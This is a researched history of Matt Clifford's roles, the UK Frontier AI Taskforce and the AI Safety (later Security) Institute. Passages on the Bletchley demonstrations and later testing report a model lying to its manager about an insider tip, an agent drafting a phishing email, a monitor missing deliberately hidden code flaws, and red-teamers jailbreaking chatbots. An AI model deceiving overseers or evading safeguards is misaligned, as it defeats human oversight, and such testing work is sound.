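# Matt Clifford, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the founding of the UK AI Safety Institute

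## Matt Clifford's part in setting up the taskforce

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small team inside the British government that tested the most advanced AI models in 2023. In November of that year it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes the institute as the first state-backed organisation for this purpose. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, advised ministers on the taskforce before it had a chair, and later became vice-chair of its advisory board. He was also one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

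Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nobody, including the developer, fully knows what such a model will be able to do before it exists. Evaluation is systematic testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. A tester might check whether the model can help plan a biological attack from start to finish, or carry out a large cyber-attack. An evaluation provides evidence about the model but does not license its sale. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before public release. It depends on model access, meaning whatever the developer lets an outside tester use. Access can range from the public chat window to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

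At the start of 2023, most of the people who could do this work were at the companies. Clifford later told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then its best model, in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it, largely with its own staff and a few outside contractors. Much of this concentration of expertise was due to money. Clifford put the rumoured cost of training GPT-4 at about $60 million, while Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that it was about $100 million. At the same hearing, the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that investment in companies trying to build super-intelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade, and that the computing power used for a single model had grown by a factor of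 100 million.

Governments had no such inside view. They had built nuclear weapons themselves and knew how that technology was progressing, but private firms were building this one. In Harry Booth's TIME profile, *Matt Clifford* (2024), Clifford pointed out that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but, until 2023, none for OpenAI or Anthropic. In Britain the job fell to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that when he arrived in June 2023, only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience in the field. Hogarth had a reason to stress this number, since he was about to show how fast he had improved on it, and it covers one ministry and leaves out the intelligence agencies. Even so, it suggests how little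 state capacity there was, meaning a government's practical ability to do a job with its own staff, equipment and knowledge, as distinct from its legal powers.

Clifford's background was in investment. In 2011 he co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people before they have a company and helps them find a co-founder. He had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, since its start in 2022. Much of what he offered was his contacts, and Booth describes him as on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms. In *Matt Clifford*, an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he said he brought a reasonable knowledge of the AI field and its players but had to learn quickly how influence works inside a government.

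### The taskforce, April to September 2023

Rishi Sunak's government first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in an update of its foreign and security strategy. It launched it as the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April, with a press release titled *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. A foundation model is an AI system trained on huge volumes of text, images, video or sound that can do many different tasks; the term covers modest models as well as the best ones. The £100 million was start-up money, on top of around £900 million for a supercomputer and other computing power, which ministers also wanted the taskforce to help steer. In November Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that £100 million was the budget for that financial year and the next.

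Ministers modelled the new taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported to the Prime Minister. The new taskforce would have an expert chair from outside the civil service, direct access to the top of government and the authority to decide quickly. But its authority had limits. Hogarth acknowledged in the progress report that the taskforce was part of DSIT, with the department's most senior civil servant answering for its spending, the Treasury applying its usual controls, and DSIT's ministers accountable to Parliament.

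The April remit had three strands: making foundation models safe and reliable, bringing them into public services, and building "sovereign" national capability. Nearly all the practical detail concerned the second and third. The money was for infrastructure and public-service procurement, the first pilots were due within six months, and the examples came from hospitals and schools. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, named safety and reliability as the taskforce's priority, but her reason was that businesses and the public would then adopt AI with confidence.

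When the government announced Hogarth as chair on 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* now put safety research first, with a deadline of the summit that Sunak had promised for later that year. AI companies had by then agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, who was Chloe Smith in June and Donelan again by August. His term began on 12 June, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, and he agreed to give up shareholdings that conflicted with the work, including one in Anthropic.

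On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Twelve days later, DSIT told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). In the same statement, the department still listed the taskforce's older aims, stronger national AI capability and public-sector uses, alongside safety research.

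The change of name came with an External Advisory Board of seven. Hogarth wanted AI researchers and security officials on it together, because several of the risks in question touch national security:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and winner of the Turing Award
- Paul Christiano, who had run the team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as people intend
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ
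- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who could speak about AI in everyday medicine
- Matt Clifford, vice-chair

The board's job was to advise. The running of the taskforce lay with Hogarth and, under him, a director and a research director.

### Clifford's posts

The dates of Clifford's first post are the least certain. In an April 2023 press release, the UK government named him as adviser to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary on the development of the taskforce while the search for a chair continued. *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, a Press Association report in The Irish Times, described him in almost the same words on 5 June, when he was still in the role. Hogarth's term as chair began a week later. By those dates, Clifford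 advised on the taskforce for about seven weeks. There is no official start or end date to check this against. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists his appointments at the department but has no entry for spring 2023.

Accounts differ on how large a role Clifford played in those weeks. Booth wrote in TIME that he "helped design" the taskforce. Clifford told ChinaTalk about "helping to set up the Institute and then doing the summit", but he must have meant the taskforce, since the institute did not exist until the summit's second day. On his personal website, he goes further and writes that he "led the design work".

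Clifford's second post is much better documented. On 10 August the UK government announced in *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* that he and Jonathan Black would be the Prime Minister's representatives for the summit. Black had been a deputy national security adviser and had prepared Britain's part in G7 and G20 meetings, so he brought diplomatic experience to the work, while Clifford brought his contacts as an investor. Clifford took a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First but remained chair of ARIA, which the government treated as a separate role.

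DSIT's register dates this appointment from 1 August to 2 November, the day the summit closed. But on Wednesday 8 November Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had started in the department ten weeks earlier, at the end of August, and that his last day would be that Friday, 10 November. Most likely, the register records the formal appointment and Clifford was describing the weeks he worked, including a handover after the summit. He mentioned such a handover to ChinaTalk.

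The third post, vice-chair of the advisory board, was meant to overlap with the second, his summit post. DSIT told Parliament that Clifford joined the board "to unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit". The taskforce was producing evidence about frontier models, the summit's organisers needed evidence to present to ministers, and Clifford now had a formal role in both efforts. The government announced the appointment on 7 September, but the trade news site UKTN (2023) dated his recruitment to August. He may have agreed before the announcement, or UKTN may have confused this post with the summit one.

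Clifford stayed on the board when the taskforce became the institute. The whole board carried over, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and DSIT's register lists him as a member of the institute's board from 3 November 2023, with the appointment still "ongoing" in February 2025. Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* still described him as a board member in the summer of 2025, when he gave up a later job as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities.

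After that the trail is thin. In September 2026 he resigned as chair of ARIA over his new job at Anthropic, and the letter to MPs in which the science minister, McDonald (2026), set out the terms of that departure contains nothing about the institute's board. On 23 September the government named a new vice-chair of the institute, Jade Leung, until then its chief technology officer, in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The announcement does not mention Clifford. He therefore served on the board for at least a year and a half, and probably until mid-2025 or later, but the day he left is not in any of these documents. (Leung also became security adviser to an "AI Taskforce". That is a newer body under Lord Vallance and has nothing to do with the one of 2023.)

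Hogarth was the only chair, first of the taskforce and then of the institute, but some secondary accounts wrongly call Clifford the taskforce's leader or the institute's co-chair. The mistake is understandable. In June 2023 *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*, from the engineering institution IET, called Clifford a member of the taskforce, when his role was to advise ministers about it. Even DSIT, in the terms of his 2025 appointment, called him vice-chair of the institute rather than of its advisory board.

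### Who decided what

Several other people helped set up the taskforce. Sunak gave it money, direct access to his office and, with the summit, a deadline for showing results. Clifford told ChinaTalk that much of what happened in 2023 came from Sunak's belief that there was a limited window in which to act. Donelan launched the taskforce with Sunak and recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only researcher in Hogarth's count, who paused his PhD to join DSIT in April. Hogarth credits Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety, though the April and June press releases do not name him.

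Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, came later as the taskforce's director, and Hogarth introduced him in that job in September. Ilott may have dealt with the plans earlier, from Downing Street, but there is no public evidence either way. Mian credited Hogarth with assembling the board and starting to build the team.

The order of events puts some limits on how large Clifford's part could have been. The government announced the taskforce a month before it named him as adviser. The press release that named him already included the £100 million, the vaccine model, the three-part remit and the reporting line, and it referred to his advice in the future tense. Either he had been advising informally before 24 April, which is quite possible, or other people had settled those features before he became involved.

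Clifford is more likely to have influenced the turn towards safety research, which happened between the April and June announcements, during his seven weeks. But in those weeks the heads of leading AI companies also signed a public letter that compared the risks of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Sunak decided to hold a summit. No published minute, advice or draft shows who proposed the new emphasis, who chose Hogarth, or whether Clifford recommended him. The public record is consistent with saying that Clifford "helped design" the taskforce. He may well have "led the design work", but so far the only source for that claim is Clifford himself.

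## What the taskforce built and showed at the Bletchley summit

The summit opened about twenty weeks after Hogarth's first day as chair. In that time he had to hire researchers, find outside specialists, arrange computing power and get companies to open their models to the government. Much of the public record of those months is his own account, given in two progress reports.

### Staff

Hogarth tracked progress with a single number, his team's combined years of frontier AI research experience. In June the total was three years, all of them Rajkumar's. Hogarth put it at over 50 in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, on 7 September, after 11 weeks of work, and at 150 in the second, on 30 October. The following February, in *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced a total of 168 years and still called it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

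Counting the people hired made some sense. Hogarth thought hiring was the hardest part of the job, because pay for machine-learning researchers had soared and the government could not match it. Emran Mian, the DSIT official, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that his colleagues had worried about this too and were "pleasantly surprised" by who came.

But a large total of years of experience is weak evidence that a team tests models well. A team can add decades by hiring a few senior people before it has tested any models. The total also counts ten years of training models the same as ten years of looking for dangerous abilities in them. Neither 2023 report gives the number of people behind the total. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that its research team had two dozen people with over 165 years of experience between them, or about seven years each.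 At that average, the 150 years reported in October 2023 would have come from about twenty people.

Better measures would have been how many models the team had tested before release, whether outsiders could reproduce the results, and whether any developer had changed a model because of them. But Hogarth had little of this to count yet. He expected the next big jump in capability in the first half of 2024, when a few companies would finish training new models.

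The best-known recruits joined on different terms. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, became research director but kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research programme in the run-up to the summit. Jade Leung, later the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter and by then ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, was to work on the social effects of AI. By February 2024 Krueger had returned to academic work, and Chowdhury and the institute had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating". Hogarth did not explain how he counted part-time or temporary staff in his total.

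### Partners and computing power

A team of about twenty could not cover biology, hacking and social harm alone, and Mian told the committee that the government had not tried to do everything in-house. The taskforce named six partner organisations in September, three more in October, and another two on 30 October. *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (Dean, 2023) reprinted the announcement of the three.

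| Subject | Partner | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Trail of Bits | Study the risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet |
| Misuse by novices | Faculty | Find out how far a language model adds to an inexperienced attacker's abilities |
| Biology | Gryphon Scientific | Study whether language models could drive rapid progress in the life sciences |
| Weak points | Advai | Look for vulnerabilities in frontier systems |
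| Risks just beyond the current frontier | ARC Evals, with Redwood Research and RAND | Assess these risks before the summit |
| Loss of human control | Apollo Research | Study failures such as a model deceiving the people who run it |
| Social effects | Collective Intelligence Project | Develop social evaluations, with its two co-founders on secondment |
| Links with scientists | Center for AI Safety | Connect the taskforce with the wider research community |
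| Shared infrastructure | OpenMined | Build tools for safety research across governments and laboratories |

Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or AI companies would be marking their own homework. But there were few experienced testers to choose from. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and Paul Christiano, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board, had co-founded its parent organisation. ARC Evals' testing experience made it useful, but also meant that the government was relying partly on the same outside testers as the companies.

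At first, the data science team at 10 Downing Street helped the taskforce with computing power. In the longer term, the taskforce planned to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with thousands of specialised chips. Hogarth wanted it for work that only companies could then afford, including large experiments in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The government promised the institute priority use of the national research computers, which would include Isambard-AI, but the machine was still unfinished at the time of the summit.

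### The demonstrations

Four of the eight roundtables on the first day at Bletchley dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the effects of using AI throughout society. The taskforce prepared a ten-minute demonstration on each. Clifford told the committee that every roundtable opened with one, but he probably meant these four, since the others were about what companies, governments and scientists should do.

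The research on misuse gave mixed results. Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and extracting data, and compared a language model's performance on each with an expert's. According to the AI Safety Institute, the study's conclusion was that models then on the market might help a novice with a limited number of these tasks. But the study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it could not measure how much the model helped. On many questions, web search and a language model gave users much the same information. The model could sometimes also coach the user through a problem, but it was wrong so often that it might set a novice back.

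Working with Faculty, the taskforce found that simple prompts could immediately get past a model's safeguards, while more elaborate methods took a couple of hours and little skill. The taskforce's own researchers also put 101 microbiology questions to models released between 2021 and 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in those two years.

For the session on loss of control, three partners supplied experiments with AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little human input:

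- ARC Evals, which later took the name METR, told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the test. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but it could not complete the steps for setting up an email account and a fake university website.
- Apollo Research had a model trade shares for a fictional company in trouble, told it that insider trading was illegal and then passed it an inside tip. It bought the shares 70% of the time and often lied about the tip to its manager.
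- Redwood Research used a weaker model to check code from a stronger one that had hidden flaws in it on purpose. The checker missed the flaws about half the time.

These were small, artificial set-ups. The institute itself warned that the trading experiment was a single example, so nobody could tell from it how likely such behaviour was in real use.

The demonstration on societal harm included a test of career advice. The researchers wrote profiles of teenagers, each with academic interests, hobbies and personality traits. They set the model up as the teenager's friend, as some existing apps do, and had it recommend a main career. They then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class, and compared the answers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended diplomat in 93% of its answers and historian in 4% if the parents were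 affluent. If they were less affluent, it recommended diplomat in 13% and historian in 74%.

The interests had not changed, so the difference came from what the model had learned to associate with the parents' background. Clifford told MPs that the model gave "less ambitious advice" when the cues suggested the person was working class. Whether a historian is less ambitious than a diplomat is debatable, but the researchers had a more concrete worry that such advice could affect what people earn. The published figures cover one profile and one unnamed model, so they show that the effect can be large but not how common it is.

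Clifford used this example to answer the complaint that the summit had ignored present-day harms in favour of distant catastrophes. It supports him on the narrow point that bias was on the programme.

Six days after the summit, Mian admitted to the committee that much of the work presented there had not gone through full scientific scrutiny: "a lot of that work has not been peer-reviewed". Three months later, the AI Safety Institute wrote more bluntly that the purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience what current models could do and what might come next. Before the summit, Hogarth had promised the "most compelling and nuanced presentations" of frontier AI risks by any government. That promise was about communication, and the taskforce could have kept it even if the research was preliminary.

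The demonstrations do not seem to have panicked the participants. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's collection of the chairs' summaries, reports that the misuse group thought GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people. The group on loss of control judged current systems relatively easy to control, though it could not rule out an existential threat from future ones. These conclusions about the models of 2023 were modest and close to what the taskforce's own research supported.

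Hogarth later said that the demonstrations and a government discussion paper on AI risks led to the companies' agreement on testing and the decision to make the taskforce a permanent institute. The dates do not fit the second part of this claim, because Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the demonstrations at Bletchley. The demonstrations may have helped with the testing agreement, but the government had been working on access to models since June.

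### Access to the models

On 12 June, Sunak announced in the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The phrase left open how early the access would be and how much of a model it would cover. In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", but officials were still negotiating the details at the end of that month.

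According to Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), a summary of a Financial Times story with unnamed sources, officials wanted to examine the models' internal operations. Developers were reluctant because this could reveal trade secrets or make them targets for cyber-attacks, and no law obliged them to agree. The two sides also discussed model weights. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that sharing those would have "significant security implications".

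On 8 November, Clifford gave the committee the fullest public account of the terms. One was what he called logging-free access, under which a company would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of its model. This matters most for national security tests. To test whether a model can help with a weapon, an official may have to ask questions that draw on secret knowledge, and a model trained on those questions could reveal some of it.

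The government was also not asking for model weights "at this stage". Clifford's principle was that testers need, at a minimum, whatever access the public will get. If a company plans to offer a model only as a chatbot, the government should be able to test the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, testers should be able to do that too. If the company plans to release the weights, the testing has to cover the full model. On this reasoning, Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama 2 model, would have to give testers much more access than OpenAI would.

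The principle works well for misuse by ordinary customers, who will have the same access as the tester, but less well if someone steals the weights, because a thief can remove safeguards that worked in the chat window. Interpretability research is also very limited without the weights. Hogarth wanted a supercomputer partly for that research, but on these terms his team could do it properly only on models whose weights were already available, which excluded GPT-4.

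It is unclear how much of this the companies had signed by the summit. Clifford referred to logging-free access in "the agreements that we have", but he also told MPs that the access agreements with the three laboratories were "very complex documents" still under negotiation. In its founding paper for the institute, the government wrote only that it would "seek" to have the companies extend access to their models from the taskforce to the new body.

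### Two tracks and a testing agreement

On the summit's first day, all 28 countries attending, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day the summit split into two meetings. Donelan chaired one, where ministers from all 28 countries agreed to commission the "State of the Science" report on AI safety. Sunak chaired the other, on testing, for a smaller group of "like-minded" governments and nine AI developers.

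China was not in Sunak's meeting, which caused some confusion about whether it took part in the second day. Reuters reported that Chinese representatives were not included in that day's talks. But Clifford told the committee that they took part in Donelan's meeting, and the South China Morning Post also reported that Chinese officials were at Bletchley on both days.

Clifford denied any disagreement with China over testing. He said the organisers had always planned a session for like-minded countries only, because the testing was intrusive and depended on shared values and long-standing security co-operation. He added that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it.

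The first reason is stronger, because Britain was unlikely to test whether models could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons alongside a country it did not trust with the results. The second described the market in 2023, and it never fitted models with public weights very well, since anyone in any country can download them. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the summit had a global layer, which the organisers expected to be thin, and a thicker layer among Western countries. The testing agreement was part of the thicker layer.

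The official text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement. On the government side, it lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. On the company side, it lists ten names, with Google and Google DeepMind appearing separately. Clifford explained that the government had invited the seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and had added Mistral, a French start-up that brought the perspective of open-source developers, and Elon Musk's xAI.

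Ministers presented the result as a firm deal. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called it a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models, before deployment, for the most extreme risks.

The statement's wording is much more cautious. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing, and acknowledged that tests of potentially harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after" release. The statement does not name any models, set a minimum time for testing, or specify what happens if a test finds a serious danger. The nearest thing to a deadline was for the British side, which was to have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models.

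The statement also ties each government's role to models "developed within their countries". Most of the nine developers were American, so on a plain reading the US government was mainly responsible for seeing that outsiders tested their models. Britain could claim a direct role with Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. For the rest, it depended on collaboration with other governments and on the companies' willingness to give it access.

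Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, pressed Clifford on access, he told the committee that in theory the companies "can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. Richard Marles, deputy prime minister of Australia, one of the governments in the room, said in the UK government's own press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Three months later Hogarth announced that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing, without naming the models or the companies.

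## How the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute

Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, in a speech at the Royal Society six days before the Bletchley summit opened. He launched it on 2 November, the summit's second day, when the taskforce became the institute. Later accounts often merge the two events. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, places the announcement at Bletchley.

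The same report traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace surprised even them. The meeting was on 24 May 2023, a month after the government had launched the taskforce, so it can't explain why the taskforce was created, though it may help to explain why it turned towards safety.

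In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies building it. This was a slight exaggeration, since ARC Evals had already tested models for two of the companies, though with their co-operation. Sunak said the companies had an incentive to compete for the best model and did not always know what their models might become capable of. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He did not want to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He planned for the government to learn to test the models before it considered legislation.

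### What carried over and what changed

Most of the taskforce moved into the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth remained chair, the advisory board stayed, and the research team became the core of the institute. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's director, became a founding director of the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

When the taskforce became an institute, Hogarth's team went from three jobs to one. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that DSIT kept the other two, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening national capability. The institute remained part of DSIT, so the work was divided within one ministry.

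The government described the institute as permanent, but it was a directorate of a ministry, set up by government policy and not by an Act of Parliament. Later ministers could therefore change it without legislation, and they have since renamed it, narrowed its remit and moved it elsewhere.

In its founding paper, the UK government gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to start with three functions:

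- Evaluate advanced AI systems.
- Carry out foundational research that companies and universities were neglecting, including better ways to evaluate models and secure ways to fine-tune them on sensitive data.
- Exchange information with companies, other governments, researchers and the public, on a voluntary basis. Competition law and trade secrets restrict what AI companies can tell each other, so the government thought the institute could act as a go-between.

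The evaluations had four priorities. One was dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with legitimate uses that could also help someone carry out a cyber-attack or develop a weapon. Another was societal impact, including bias, privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy. A third was how well a system's safeguards and security withstood attack. The last was abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as a system's ability to deceive the people in charge or copy itself.

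The institute's immediate task was to prepare tests for powerful new models, including open-source ones. Companies expected to release such models in 2024, and the UK government wanted the tests ready before the launches. The institute also began with agreements to work on testing with its new American counterpart and with Singapore.

### Limits and money

The founding paper limited the institute's authority. The institute was not a regulator and would not decide government regulations, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for release decisions. The government hoped companies would act on risks it identified, but gave the institute no power to make them do so.

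There were practical reasons for these limits. A company has less to fear from a tester who cannot block its product, and in 2023 the government needed companies to give it access. But a week earlier, Sunak had offered the public "peace of mind" and spoken of ensuring that AI systems were safe before release. The institute's powers fit poorly with those statements, because it could warn people about a dangerous model but could not stop its release.

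The government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. The paper does not give the annual amount. The original £100 million covered two financial years, so an even split would have been about £50 million a year.

The AI Security Institute later put its funding at £66 million per financial year. The New York Times reported £360 million in government money, probably a total for several years, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at that rate. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

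The institute had priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of public computers that included Isambard-AI and Dawn, a machine in Cambridge. It therefore did not have to buy all its own computing power, which would have been difficult on its budget.

### Access to models after Bletchley

In April 2024, two months after Hogarth announced the start of pre-deployment testing, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their upcoming models. Of the leading laboratories, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

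Both accounts could be true, since the institute could have started with one company while the others held back. But one company was much less than Sunak's "historic agreement" had suggested. Access then improved, and in June 2024 Anthropic announced that the institute had tested its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to the New York Times, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had used both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial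 Intelligence*, 2026).

In reply to the minister, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. This was one speaker's summary, but if it is right, British access depends on the White House as well as on the companies.

It is also unclear how much access the institute has. The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create their leading models, but the institute claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps the companies, which decide what to show the institute, explain their general methods but withhold the details of training.

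### What the tests found

By the time the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, it had tested more than 30 models. One set of tests measured hacking skills with apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. Models completed about a tenth of these tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025.

The institute also tested two models, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks, which are methods for getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later model, which had better safeguards.

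The institute's testers were still getting past chatbots' safeguards in 2026. The New York Times described four who tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The same red team, a group that simulates attacks, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. By then the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

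The models' hacking abilities had also grown since Bletchley, where the taskforce had shown that models might help a novice with a few separate parts of an attack. One of the institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled person 20 hours. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly.

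Testing closed models can also give some warning about open ones, whose weights are public. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the institute finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, the government may have less than half a year before an open model with a similar ability is free to download, after which no company can reliably restore its safeguards.

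### Whether the findings changed anything

There is good evidence that the institute's findings have led companies to strengthen their safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that the team shares its results with companies, which then "try to fix it" and report back. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed weaknesses the institute reported, and Anthropic wrote that one universal jailbreak had led it to redesign part of its safeguards. Davies and both companies have an interest in showing that the partnership works, but the companies also admitted flaws in their own products, which makes their accounts more credible.

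Cases in which the institute changed a release are much harder to find. No company appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a model because of the institute's tests. Anthropic withheld Mythos, but it announced that decision before the institute published its results. Earlier, private findings may have influenced the decision. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so its public record could leave out some of its influence.

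### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

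The change mainly reduced work on societal impacts, one of the four original priorities. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The career-advice experiment from Bletchley, in which a model's answers changed with the parents' occupations, would be hard to justify under the new remit. The institute has continued other work on society, publishing research in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people and studying how society can become more resilient as AI spreads.

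Loss of control also stayed in the remit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute still tests whether models can copy themselves or evade human control. The change was therefore narrower than the new name might suggest, but it mattered to anyone who had hoped for public testing of discrimination.

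Critics also worried about closer ties with the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cited a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities could themselves threaten national security. The partnership alone does not show that the AI Safety Institute was helping to put models into military use, since defence scientists also have knowledge it needs to test for weapons risks.

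### The institute in late 2026

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The descriptions overlap because the new office includes both 10 Downing Street and core Cabinet Office functions.

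The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister but risked disrupting its work. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, which he compared to three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

Burnham also set up the AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance in the same office. Despite its name, its work is closest to what the institute did not carry over in 2023, which was spreading AI through public services and using it for economic growth. The July announcements do not place the institute under the Taskforce, but the two share people. Jade Leung is vice-chair of one and security adviser to the other. Ilott, who helped found the institute, now leads the Taskforce's officials, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

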